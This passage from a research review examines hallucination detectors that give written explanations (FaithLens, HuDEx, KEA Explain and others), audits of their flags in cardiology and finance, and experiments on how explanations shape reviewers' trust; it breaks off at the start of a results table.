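Using other models for the check can help, as it did with InterrogateLLM. In *PROVE* (2026), which tests answers to questions about medical images, checking by other models was more accurate than self-checking for every answering model. But a second model's answer doesn't come with a source either. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) contrasts Chain-of-Verification, which relies on a model to detect its own errors, with checking the log of which tools actually ran.

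In the chemistry study, every flag can be traced to a database record or a physical law that a reviewer can inspect. This helped when the database was misleading. An early version of the check flagged 116 values for the band gap, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. The database's values came from a computational method that underestimates the gap, and the researchers could discover this because they knew which record each flag came from.

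## Detectors that give a verdict together with written reasons

Other detectors return a verdict with a short written explanation, such as "Hallucinated, because the minutes give the cost as £2.1 million." A reviewer can read this faster than a table of questions and answers, and it often helps her find the error quickly. But it is harder to tell how the reasons relate to the verdict, which depends partly on whether the detector wrote them before or after giving it.

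### Before, with or after the verdict

A language model generates each token from the text before it, so written reasons can influence the verdict only if they come first.

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that reads a document and a claim, then writes a chain of reasoning, a short explanation for the user, and finally a label. Because the label comes last, the reasoning and explanation may have influenced it, but only an experiment on the detector can show whether they did.

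*HuDEx* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that is trained on both detection and explanation and gives its verdict and explanation together. The example instructions end by asking it to decide whether the text is hallucinated and explain the decision. The model still has to write one before the other, and if it writes the verdict first, the explanation can't have influenced it. If a developer requests the two in separate prompts, neither can influence the other unless the developer includes the first output in the second prompt. The paper allows for both combined and separate steps, so a reviewer would have to know how her copy is set up.

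*SLM Meets LLM* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design in which a small classifier flags a sentence and a large language model then explains the flag. The explanation is post hoc, so it can't have caused the flag.

### Learning from another model's explanations

HuDEx is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Lee and colleagues trained on four sets of examples with known labels. One set, FactCHD, already had explanations. For the other three, two parts of HaluEval and the dialogue set FaithDial, Llama 3 70B generated an explanation and a label for each example. Lee and colleagues kept the explanation if the label matched the known one, which happened in 93.7% of cases. Most of the rest had the wrong format. Among correctly formatted responses, 98.3% of the labels matched.

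That figure is surprisingly high. When Lee and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B as a detector on other examples from the same collections, it was right only 47.9% of the time on FaithDial, and 71.8% and 82.7% of the time on the two parts of HaluEval. The paper does not explain the gap, but the model probably had help when it wrote the training explanations, perhaps a prompt that included the known label. If it was given the label, a match shows only that it could argue for a given answer.

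Even without such help, a model can give a correct label and an incorrect explanation. Lee and colleagues had people check a sample of the explanations but don't report how many failed.

HuDEx therefore learned to write the kind of text that Llama 3 70B produces alongside a correct label. This training can teach it useful habits, such as naming the detail that conflicts with the source, but it can't teach HuDEx to describe how it reaches its own verdicts, because another model wrote the explanations before HuDEx had judged anything. The separate text generator in Jacovi and Goldberg's example has the same limitation.

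HuDEx detected hallucinations more accurately than both larger models on new examples from the collections it was trained on. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. In FactCHD, which has no background text, a hallucination is a false statement. In FaithDial and the first two HaluEval sets, it is content that the background text doesn't support.

| Test set | HuDEx | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
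|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, dialogue | 80.6 | 72.5 | 71.8 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 89.6 | 86.6 | 82.7 |
| FactCHD | 70.3 | 61.2 | 59.4 |
| FaithDial | 58.8 | 50.6 | 47.9 |
| HaluEval, summaries (not in training) | 77.9 | 61.9 | 69.6 |
| HaluEval, general queries (not in training) | 72.6 | 78.0 | 76.2 |

The last row is probably the best guide to how HuDEx would do on unfamiliar material, because its questions come from real users. HuDEx scored lowest of the three there. On FaithDial, none of the three did much better than chance.

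### Rewarding explanations that help another model

The training of FaithLens also began with a larger model's explanations. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think wrote reasoning, an explanation and a label for claims with known labels, and Si and colleagues filtered the results in three ways:

1. They dropped every example with a wrong label.
2. They kept an explanation only if adding it made the correct label more probable for Llama 3.1 8B, which had already seen the document, the claim and the reasoning.
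3. They kept an example only if showing it to Llama 3.1 8B also helped with at least half of a varied set of other claims.

Llama 3.1 8B then learned to imitate the examples that were left. In a second stage, the model wrote several outputs for each claim, and training made the outputs with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was

$$R = R_{\text{pred}} + R_{\text{exp}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

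Each part is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the label is correct, and the last is 1 if the output has the right format. The middle part, *R*_exp, is 1 if an untrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which the paper calls a novice, gives the correct label after reading the document, the claim and the explanation.

*R*_exp depends on whether the novice's answer matches the known label, regardless of FaithLens's own label. Suppose the council minutes put the cost of the bridge repair at £2.1 million and the claim puts it at £3.1 million. FaithLens generates an explanation that the figures differ, but labels the claim as supported. The output earns nothing for the label, but if the explanation leads the novice to the correct label, it still earns two points out of three, even though the explanation contradicts the verdict.

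Now suppose that FaithLens gives the same wrong label because it treated the two figures as close enough, and the explanation gives this reason. The explanation may well lead the novice to the wrong label, and the output would then get one point. So when the verdict is wrong, this reward can be higher for a misleading account of the verdict than for a faithful one. This is reasonable if the aim is to help readers find errors, and Si and colleagues describe their aim as clear and informative explanations. The novice also has the document, so it can get the label right without any help from the explanation.

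Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on 12 sets of claims that came with documents to check them against. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and supported claims. FaithLens scored 86.4, compared with 56.3 for Llama 3.1 8B before the FaithLens training and 80.7 for MiniCheck, which gives no explanations. GPT-5.2 scored nearly the same as FaithLens, at 86.1, but checking about 1,200 claims cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and about 10 cents with FaithLens.

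### Splitting the verdict into weighted criteria

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, try to make the verdict itself easier to follow. Their detector sees only a question and an answer, so this is closed-book detection, and a hallucination is a wrong answer. A language model (Qwen2.5 7B) first picks criteria that suit the question, such as factual grounding or consistency of dates, and gives each a weight. It then comments on the answer under each criterion and ends with a score from 1 to 10, where 10 means fully reliable. The paper defines the final score as

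$$s_p = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i s_i$$

Here *m* is the number of criteria, *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the answer's score on it. The weights add up to 1.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics, and the answer given is Norway, but the correct answer is Switzerland. The table uses the paper's weights, but the scores are invented because the example doesn't include scores for the separate criteria.

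| Criterion | Weight | Score (invented) | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Temporal consistency | 0.2 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Semantic precision | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 3.8 |

A detector that flags every answer with a total below 5 would flag this one. If factual grounding had scored 5, the total would be 5.6 and the detector would not flag the answer. The result also depends on the weights. If temporal consistency had a weight of 0.6 and factual grounding only 0.2, the same three scores would give a total of 6.6, and a plainly wrong answer would pass.

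A reviewer can't tell from the arithmetic why factual grounding got a 2. The comment next to the score, that the Games took place in St. Moritz, comes from the model's memory. The scoring guide in the instructions leaves room for argument, since it gives 1 or 2 points for several false claims or an invented story, and 3 to 5 for an error such as naming the wrong event. A reviewer can also see that the model gave facts three times the weight of dates, but not why.

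The paper's own example also raises doubts about whether the model calculates the weighted sum. The final score is 1, which is possible only if every criterion scored 1, the minimum. Yet the model's comment on temporal consistency identifies no problem with dates, so that criterion should have scored high. The instructions in the appendix explain the mismatch. They have the model write the criteria and weights, an analysis and an overall score, and a program reads off only the overall score. The model is supposed to use the formula to reach that score, but nothing ensures that it does. A developer could fix this by having the model score each criterion and a program calculate the weighted sum.

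Training doesn't enforce the formula either. The reward for a well-formed output is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|s_p - s_l|}{9}$$

where *s*_l is a target score based on how similar the answer is to a known correct answer. If the target is 2 and the model writes 4, the reward is 1 − 2/9, or about 0.78. It would be the same if the model had listed irrelevant criteria or weights that didn't add up. Yang and colleagues also run the detector five times on each answer and average the totals. Each run can choose different criteria and weights, so a single write-up accounts for only a fifth of the score behind the flag.

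Averaged over four sets of questions, the detector itself had an AUROC of 0.882 for answers from Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.780 for the best alternative, a classifier that uses the answering model's internal activations. Part of that lead may come from how the study measured truth. The program BLEURT compared each answer with the correct one, and its similarity scores served as both the training targets and the test labels. When the researchers replaced BLEURT with judgments by DeepSeek-V3 on one set of questions, the lead over the same classifier shrank from 7.7 points to 0.4.

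### Reasoning first can make strict limits harder to meet

Writing out reasons before a verdict takes extra time and money, so it matters whether the verdicts improve. When Si and colleagues prompted general models such as GPT-4.1 to explain themselves before giving a label, accuracy hardly changed. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning raised a detector's overall accuracy but lowered its recall when it was allowed very few false alarms.

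These two results can both hold, as an invented and rather extreme example shows. A collection has 1,000 sound texts and 100 hallucinated ones, and a company will accept false alarms on at most 10 of the sound texts (1%). Without reasoning, the detector's scores are spread out, and a high threshold flags 60 hallucinated texts and 10 sound ones, for 95.5% accuracy and 60% recall. With reasoning, the detector gives almost every text a score of either 0.01 or 0.99. It gives 0.99 to 90 hallucinated texts and 30 sound ones, so its accuracy rises to 96.4%. But 30 false alarms exceed the limit, and because these 120 texts all have the same score, the company could only meet the limit by raising the threshold above 0.99, which would leave every hallucinated text unflagged.

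A developer who needs very few false alarms should compare detectors at the highest false-alarm rate she can accept, because the one with the best average accuracy could be the wrong choice. If she turns reasoning off, though, the reviewer loses the written reasons, and an explanation added afterwards is not part of how the detector reached its verdict.

### Explaining another system's flag

Hu and colleagues accept that loss in exchange for speed in their two-stage design. A small classifier quickly checks every sentence, and the large model writes only about the flagged ones. Since most sentences in normal use are sound, the large model is idle most of the time. It receives the source and the flagged sentence, with instructions to treat the sentence as a hallucination and explain why it is one.

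This causes trouble when the flag is a false alarm. The large model may write that the source supports the sentence after all, and the user then sees a flag next to an argument against it. Hu and colleagues tested three ways of handling such disagreements:

- **Vanilla:** GPT-4 Turbo simply explains why the text is a hallucination.
- **Fallback:** it may answer "UNKNOWN" if it can't find a suitable explanation.
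- **Categorized:** it also assigns the text to one of several detailed types of hallucination. One additional category means that the text isn't a hallucination.

The researchers took sound and hallucinated texts from four datasets and treated them all as flagged, instead of running a small classifier. The sound texts stood in for false alarms. People then read the explanations and marked those that actually argued that the text was sound.

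Hu and colleagues describe the rate of disagreement as high with the vanilla prompt. The fallback option helped little, because GPT-4 Turbo often wrote explanations that contradicted the flag without using the word "UNKNOWN". It marked nearly all of its disagreements when given the categories, so a program could filter them out. About 0.1% to 1% of explanations still contradicted the flag after filtering.

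| Dataset | Disagreements marked (fallback) | Disagreements marked (categorized) | False alarms it objected to (categorized) | Objections that were right (categorized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 21% | 99.7% | 78% | 99% |
| NHNet | 38% | 99.8% | 82% | 81% |
| HaluEval, question answering | 42% | 99.8% | 61% | 90% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 8% | 99.9% | 67% | 76% |

The last two columns matter more to a reviewer. Even with the categories, GPT-4 Turbo objected to only 61% to 82% of the false alarms. For the other 18% to 39%, it assigned the sound text to a type of hallucination and almost always argued accordingly. These explanations agree with the flag, so the filter keeps them. On the HaluEval summaries, about a quarter of the objections were also mistaken, which means that the filter would have removed explanations of real errors. (GPT-4 Turbo is an old model by 2026 standards, and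 a current one might make fewer of both mistakes.)

Hu and colleagues suggest withholding a text when the two systems disagree, or using the disagreement to improve the classifier. The explanation still does not affect the original flag, but it can affect what the user sees.

The experiment also shows that agreement between an explanation and a flag is weak evidence of faithfulness. The researchers had assigned the flags themselves, and no classifier had judged the texts, so none of the explanations could have correctly described how a classifier reached its decision. Yet after filtering, at least 99% of them agreed with the flag.

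### Explanations built from a comparison of graphs

*KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) also adds the explanation after flagging a text, but it gives the language model specific differences to write about. It turns texts into knowledge graphs, which are sets of linked facts such as (France, capital, Paris).

1. A language model converts the text into a graph.
2. The detector builds a reference graph from the source document or, if there isn't one, from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with descriptions from Wikidata and Wikipedia.
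3. For each fact in the text, it picks the most similar fact in the reference graph. It also groups labels with similar meanings.
4. A formula called a graph kernel compares the text's graph with the selected reference facts and gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The detector flags the text if the similarity is below a threshold.
5. For a flagged text, the program looks for pairs of facts that agree in two parts and differ in the third, such as (France, capital, Rome) and (France, capital, Paris). It then works out the changes that would correct the text: remove Rome and add Paris.
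6. A language model turns these differences into an explanation.

The kernel labels each item in a graph, then repeatedly updates each label using the labels of neighboring items. One wrong name therefore also affects the labels around it, so it can lower the similarity by more than a single mismatched label would.

The resulting explanation gives both the mistake and its correction, and a reviewer can look up the reference fact. This makes it stronger evidence than a paragraph a model writes from memory. It also reflects the cause of the flag more closely than GPT-4 Turbo's explanations do in the two-stage design, because the score and the explanation come from the same graphs.

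However, the score depends on the overall similarity to the selected facts, while the explanation depends on contradictory pairs in the full graphs. Suppose a text correctly mentions a small village festival that is missing from Wikidata. The similarity falls because nothing matches the festival, and the detector may flag the text for that alone. But the program then has no contradictory pair to explain, or it may find one elsewhere in the text that contributed little to the score. Haskins and Adams suspect that missing entries like this caused many of the false alarms when they tested the detector with Wikidata.

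The explanation also leaves out the threshold, which was 0.15 on one set of news summaries and 0.5 on another. A summary with a similarity of 0.3 would be classified as sound under the first threshold and hallucinated under the second, even with the same differences between the graphs. Haskins and Adams chose the thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy on each set, reaching 76.1% and 71.1%. The best competing graph-based method reached 79.2% and 78.1%.

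### What ratings of explanations measure

Researchers usually evaluate explanations by having people or a language model rate them. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o give each explanation up to three points for factuality (whether it was accurate and free of contradictions) and up to three for clarity. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate readability, helpfulness and informativeness.

A good factuality rating has some value for a reviewer because factuality bears on whether the flagged content is wrong and what evidence shows it. But a rater who sees only the text and its source can't tell what produced the flag. In the council example, the explanation that blamed the wrong figure would probably get top marks for factuality, clarity and helpfulness, while the true explanation, that the sentence was too long, would look poor.

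Results for FaithLens show that ratings can change a lot while the verdicts stay about as accurate. Si and colleagues retrained the model without the parts of the training that target explanations:

| Version | Detection (macro-F1) | Average explanation rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| Without the reward for explanations | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Without the filter for explanations | 85.8 | 83.4 |

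GPT-4.1 also rated the chain of reasoning that FaithLens writes before its explanation, giving it an average of only 75.5. Both texts come before the label and either could have influenced it, so a developer who shows users only the explanation, which was rated higher, may be hiding part of what led to the flag.

Human judges reached similar conclusions about the explanations. They compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples and found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%. Most readability comparisons were ties, and GPT-4o won more of the rest than FaithLens did.

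The HuDEx ratings are harder to interpret. Llama 3 70B's explanations got their highest factuality rating on FaithDial, 2.59 out of 3 compared with 2.22 for HuDEx, even though its verdicts there were right less than half the time. Lee and colleagues don't make clear whether the rated explanations belonged to those same verdicts. If they did, GPT-4o rated many explanations of wrong verdicts highly for factuality.

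Si and colleagues avoided this problem by rating only the explanations of correct verdicts. This makes the comparison between systems cleaner, but it leaves out the cases where a good explanation could do the most harm. A reviewer also sees explanations of false alarms, without knowing in advance which ones they are.

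## What reviewers find when they audit flags

A reviewer audits a flag by independently checking whether the flagged content is wrong and whether the detector's evidence is sound. When researchers do this for hundreds of flags, they also learn how far to trust the detector.

### Auditing one flag

Suppose that a summary of the council minutes says that work on the bridge will start in June, and a detector flags this claim. Its record contains the question "When will work on the bridge start?", the answer "September", and a quotation from the minutes: "Resurfacing of the approach road to the bridge will begin in September." The reviewer can take five steps:

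1. **Read the claim in its original sentence.** Many detectors check a rewritten claim, and the rewriting can change the meaning. If the summary had only said that work *could* start in June, this step would expose a fault in how the detector extracted the claim. The reviewer should also check whose claim it is. *HalluPeer* (2026) tests detectors on peer reviews of scientific papers, and some of its false alarms came from reviewers quoting exaggerated claims in the papers.
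2. **Check the question for a false premise.** The question here assumes only that work will start. "When will the £3.1 million repair start?" would contain a wrong figure, and the detector might find no answer even if the June date were right. Kamoi and colleagues found many questions with inherited errors like this. The fault is in the question writing.
3. **Check the quoted answer against the evidence.** The reviewer opens the minutes and makes sure that the quotation is about the same thing, period and units as the claim. September is the date for the approach road, so the detector misread its evidence.
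4. **Look for evidence the detector missed.** A timetable in an appendix puts the start of the bridge repair in June. This exposes a fault in the search, which is common because many detectors see only a few retrieved passages.
5. **Classify the result.** The minutes support the claim, so the flag is a false alarm.

If the timetable had given July, the flag would have been right even though the detector's evidence for it was wrong, so it makes sense to record separately whether the claim is wrong and whether the evidence shows it. The reviewer can skip the second step for a detector that gives written reasons without questions.

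*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) audits flags on steps in worked solutions and sorts them into four classes: false alarms that are simply wrong, false alarms that a stricter reader could defend, unclear cases, and flags on steps that are defective although the dataset labels them correct.

### An audit of 606 flags in cardiology

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid audited every claim their system rejected on its first pass. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1 mini split the answers into claims and compared each with five passages from European cardiology guidelines, giving a verdict, a short reason and a reference to a passage. The researchers ran the system three times in each of four variants, which differed in how they divided the guidelines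 into passages and how narrowly they searched them.

A hallucination in this study is a claim that contradicts the guidelines. Reviewers sorted the flags into four classes. The last column counts each distinct claim once, however often the system flagged it.

| Class | What the audit found | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | The guidelines contradict the claim | 284 | 59 |
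| Verifier error | The claim is consistent with the guidelines | 235 | 75 |
| Cross-source deviation | Another source supports the claim, and the guidelines don't directly contradict it | 50 | 18 |
| Version mismatch | The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 8 |
| Total | | 606 | 160 |

Precision was 46.9% (284 of 606) for flags and 36.9% (59 of 160) for distinct claims. Precision was higher for flags because the system flagged each true hallucination 4.8 times on average and each of the other claims 3.2 times. A reviewer who sees the output of a single run should expect precision close to the higher figure (44.7% to 50.6%, depending on the variant), while one who works through a combined list without repeats should expect the lower figure.

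Both figures also depend on what counts as a correct flag. A clinic that wants current advice would probably welcome a flag on an outdated recommendation. Counting the version mismatches as correct raises flag precision to 53.0%.

Agreement among the variants was informative, but only when all four agreed:

| Variants that flagged the claim | Distinct claims | Share that were true hallucinations |
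|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 26.0% |
| 2 | 35 | 22.9% |
| 3 | 20 | 35.0% |
| 4 | 55 | 56.4% |

Even among the 55 claims that all four variants flagged, 24 were not true hallucinations. The variants all used the same model to judge claims, so they could repeat the same misreading. A reviewer who checked only these 55 claims would also miss 28 of the 59 true hallucinations.

A second model, GPT-5.4, helped somewhat. It rechecked all 606 flags and upheld 383, of which 234 (61%) were true hallucinations. But it also upheld 113 of the 235 flags that the audit had classed as verifier errors. Masimov and colleagues recommend re-examining these 113, and the audit may have been wrong about some of them. One clinical expert reviewed the 62 claims first classed as hallucinations and reclassified three, but no second expert checked her decisions.

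By acting on false alarms, the system changed 15 of the 75 claims in the verifier-error class from correct to wrong.

Low precision also occurs outside cardiology. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares a detector's flags with human annotations of answers based on retrieved documents. Of 2,584 flagged claims, 1,035 (40.1%) overlapped with text that annotators had marked as hallucinated. The method for matching claims to the marked text was approximate, so this figure is an estimate.

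### Unsupported claims that turn out to be true

An unsupported claim can still be true, as with the BBC journalists' summaries. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) checks support and truth separately in an audit of AI agents that answer financial questions. The agents can search the web and use other tools, and a log records what they retrieve.

The first stage of the audit checks whether the log supports a claim, in which case the claim is "grounded". The second stage checks whether the claim is true, using outside sources if necessary. A claim counts as hallucinated only if it is ungrounded and the evidence refutes it. These are four cases from the paper:

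| Claim | Supported by the log? | True? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop Mart's shares had risen 16.6% since the start of the year | No | No, they had fallen about 17% | Hallucinated |
| The cost of capital includes lenders' interest and investors' required return | No | Yes | Verified but ungrounded |
| Core property assets yield 5–5.5% when interest rates are high | No | Unclear | Unverified |
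| Inflation averaged roughly 3% from 1915 to 1970 | Yes | No, it was about 2.5% | Grounded |

In the last case, the agent had copied the figure from someone's reading notes on an investment book. The claim is false, but the audit doesn't count it as a hallucination because the error came from the source.

If a detector had flagged every ungrounded claim as a hallucination, between 42.72% and 91.45% of its flags would have been false alarms, depending on which of 18 combinations of model and software produced the answers. These percentages include only claims that the audit confirmed as true. Most of the other ungrounded claims were unverified rather than refuted. At the upper end of the range, GPT-6 Astra's ungrounded claims were about 91% true, 8% unverified and 0.2% refuted. At the lower end, the figures for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were about 43%, 40% and 18%.

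An investment firm may want to know that a figure has no source even when the figure is correct. But a reviewer who takes "ungrounded" to mean "false" would delete many true statements.

The auditor in this study was a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. On samples of claims, its judgments matched those of financial experts about 92% of the time at both stages, roughly as often as the experts agreed with each other. A further check withdrew a refutation if the evidence did not contradict the answer's actual content, much like the first step of the bridge audit.

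### Is a flawed explanation a warning sign?

To save time, a reviewer might look for mistakes in a detector's written reasons before checking any evidence. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined such mistakes by having 11 language models judge whether Chinese news claims were true and explain their conclusions. Annotators compared 22,000 explanations with evidence from fact-checking sites and other official sources, and found flaws in 4,891. Of these, 4,463 (91.2%) came with a wrong conclusion and 428 with a correct one.

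The paper's text describes this percentage as the share of wrong conclusions that had flawed explanations, but it is the share of flawed explanations that had wrong conclusions. The first share can't be calculated from the counts, because the paper doesn't report how many of the 22,000 conclusions were wrong. The models' average accuracy on the whole dataset was about 76%, which suggests that roughly 5,200 were wrong. If so, about 86% of the wrong conclusions and under 3% of the correct ones had flawed explanations.

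Flaws in an explanation are strongly associated with false conclusions, but they are of limited use as a warning sign. The annotators needed the evidence to find the flaws, and anyone who has the evidence can check the conclusion directly. Part of the association is also unavoidable, because it is hard to defend a false conclusion without saying something false.

In one example, a model confirmed a rumor that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people, and cited a police report and the local government. The police had found that no such case occurred. Nothing in the explanation would make a reader suspicious, and invented facts like these were the most common flaw. (The table leaves out five explanations that did not follow the instructions.)

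| Flaw | Explanations | Share with a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 1,703 | 92% |
| Facts that conflict with the real ones | 1,340 | 95% |
| Sweeping generalizations | 716 | 92% |
| Too vague or cautious | 451 | 94% |
| Misreading of the claim | 362 | 81% |
| Self-contradiction | 314 | 77% |

A careful reader could often notice the last four kinds without looking anything up. In one explanation, for example, Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid from 2009 to 2018, "for a total of 8 years". Visible flaws are a good reason to check a verdict early, but these four kinds make up only about 38% of the flawed explanations, so the absence of a visible flaw should not reassure a reviewer much.

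Guo and colleagues describe factual errors in explanations as the main reason for wrong conclusions, but their counts show only that the two occur together. A model could also have reached the wrong conclusion first and then generated false facts to support it.

### Estimating missed hallucinations

An audit of flagged claims measures precision, but it can't show how many hallucinations the detector missed. Suppose that a detector checks 1,000 claims and flags 100, and that reviewers find 60 true hallucinations among the flags. They would get this result in both of the following cases:

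| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations among the 100 flagged claims | 60 | 60 |
| Hallucinations among the 900 unflagged claims | 9 | 90 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 60 of 69, or 87% | 60 of 150, or 40% |

To tell the cases apart, the reviewers have to check some unflagged claims. Say they pick 100 of the 900 at random and find three hallucinations. Their best estimate is then that 3% of the 900, or 27, are hallucinated. That makes recall 60 out of 87, or 69%. But the 95% confidence interval for the 3% runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the detector may have missed anywhere from 6 to 77 hallucinations, and its recall could be anywhere between 44% and 91%.

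Smaller samples can be very misleading. *One note in three* (2026) uses a panel of models to decide which suspected omissions in AI-written clinical notes are real. In a pilot audit of 15 suspicions that the panel had rejected, none had been rejected because the "missing" fact appeared elsewhere in the note. In a larger audit of 40, a quarter had been rejected for this reason. A clinician later reviewed ten of the 40 for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) and found that the panel had not rejected any real omissions, but the confidence interval for the panel's error rate still reached 27.8%.

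An audit of flags can easily exaggerate recall. In the cardiology study, the four variants together flagged all 59 true hallucinations, but those 59 were drawn only from claims that at least one variant had flagged. Masimov and colleagues therefore also sampled claims that the system had accepted as supported.

GPT-5.4 rechecked 300 of these claims and disputed 11. The clinical expert then reviewed all 11, along with 89 chosen at random from the other 289, without seeing the models' verdicts. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, and so were two of the 89. Disputed claims were overrepresented in her sample, so the estimate weights each group by its share of the 300:

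$$\hat{p} = \frac{289}{300}\cdot\frac{2}{89} + \frac{11}{300}\cdot\frac{3}{11} \approx 0.022 + 0.010 = 0.032$$

An estimated 3.2% of the accepted claims were therefore wrong, with a confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. The system accepted 14,274 claims over all its runs, so the estimate implies about 452 wrong ones. With 284 correct flags, recall would be only about 39%, though the confidence interval allows anything from 23% to 75%. The errors were small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

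Sampling also depends on reviewers recognizing errors. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, students and AI researchers check chatbot answers to medical questions, and had GPT-5 look for further errors. Medical experts and fact-checkers then ruled on 834 sections of these answers. On nearly all of these sections, the first reviewers had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. In about 70% of the comparisons, a first reviewer had passed a section in which the medical expert found an error. The 834 sections were those where an error seemed likely, so this is not a general miss rate. The experts had also read comments on the suspected errors before making their final decisions, and the comments may have swayed them.

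GPT-5 had passed 173 sections in which the medical expert found an error, so it could not replace the human reviewers. The human reviewers also disagreed with each other. When two experts reviewed the same section, they disagreed in 22 of 114 cases, and pairs of fact-checkers disagreed in 66 of 203. An estimate based on one reviewer, such as the cardiology study's, might therefore have been quite different with another reviewer.

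## How explanations change reviewers' decisions

Auditing a flag thoroughly takes time, so many reviewers will decide from the detector's explanation instead. They can over-rely on the detector by accepting a wrong verdict, for example by deleting a true sentence that it flagged. They can also under-rely on it by rejecting a correct verdict, for example by keeping a false sentence that it flagged.

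Average accuracy can hide both. Suppose that two reviewers see the same 100 verdicts, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 70 of 70 | 49 of 70 |
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 70% |
| Over-reliance (wrong verdicts accepted) | 100% | 30% |
| Under-reliance (right verdicts rejected) | 0% | 30% |

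Reviewer A accepts every verdict and so adds nothing to the detector. Reviewer B catches most of the detector's mistakes but also rejects 21 correct verdicts. If the detector were right 90% of the time, A would decide correctly 90% of the time and B would still do so 70% of the time. If the detector were right only half the time, A would drop to 50%. An average is therefore of little use unless researchers also report decisions on right and wrong verdicts separately.

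The experiments below report them separately, but none used hallucination flags. Participants judged either other people's claims about the world or a model's answers to exam questions and puzzles.

### Explanations against search results

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023; not the FaithLens team) reports the experiment that later studies build on. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool each other. Half the claims were true, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

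The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program. A third saw a short explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from those paragraphs, including its verdict. A fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

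ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those with the paragraphs and 74% for those with the explanation. Reading the explanation took 1.0 minute per claim and reading the paragraphs took 2.5, so the explanation looks like the better tool. The picture changes when the claims are divided by whether ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right verdict:

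| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

There were only two possible answers, so an accuracy of 35% means that people accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. People who saw only the claim got 51% of the same claims wrong, so some of these mistakes would have happened anyway, but people did worse with the explanation than with no help.

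People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests that most of them noticed nothing unusual. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a true claim that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation said that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx.

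Showing people ChatGPT's arguments both for and against a claim significantly reduced over-reliance, but it made them less accurate when a single explanation would have been right. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth in its argument against the claim but repeated that he was third in its argument for it, and some people believed the wrong ranking. People mostly chose the side that sounded stronger. In about a quarter of cases, both explanations supported the same answer, and people adopted it.

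Adding the paragraphs to the explanation raised reviewers' accuracy on the wrong verdicts from 35% to 43%. The difference was not significant in the paper's test, although the introduction describes it as a significant reduction in over-reliance. With 16 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Reviewers took 2.7 minutes per claim with the combination, slightly longer than with the paragraphs alone.

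No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons. The experiment therefore can't show whether people followed the explanation or just the verdict in it.

### Reasoning traces, summaries and two-sided arguments

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow an explanation but could not solve the problems themselves. One group saw only the answer.

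Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Some saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and others saw a summary of that trace by GPT-4o mini. Two more groups saw explanations that another model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. One group's explanations argued only that the answer was right, while the other's gave reasons for and against it.

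| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
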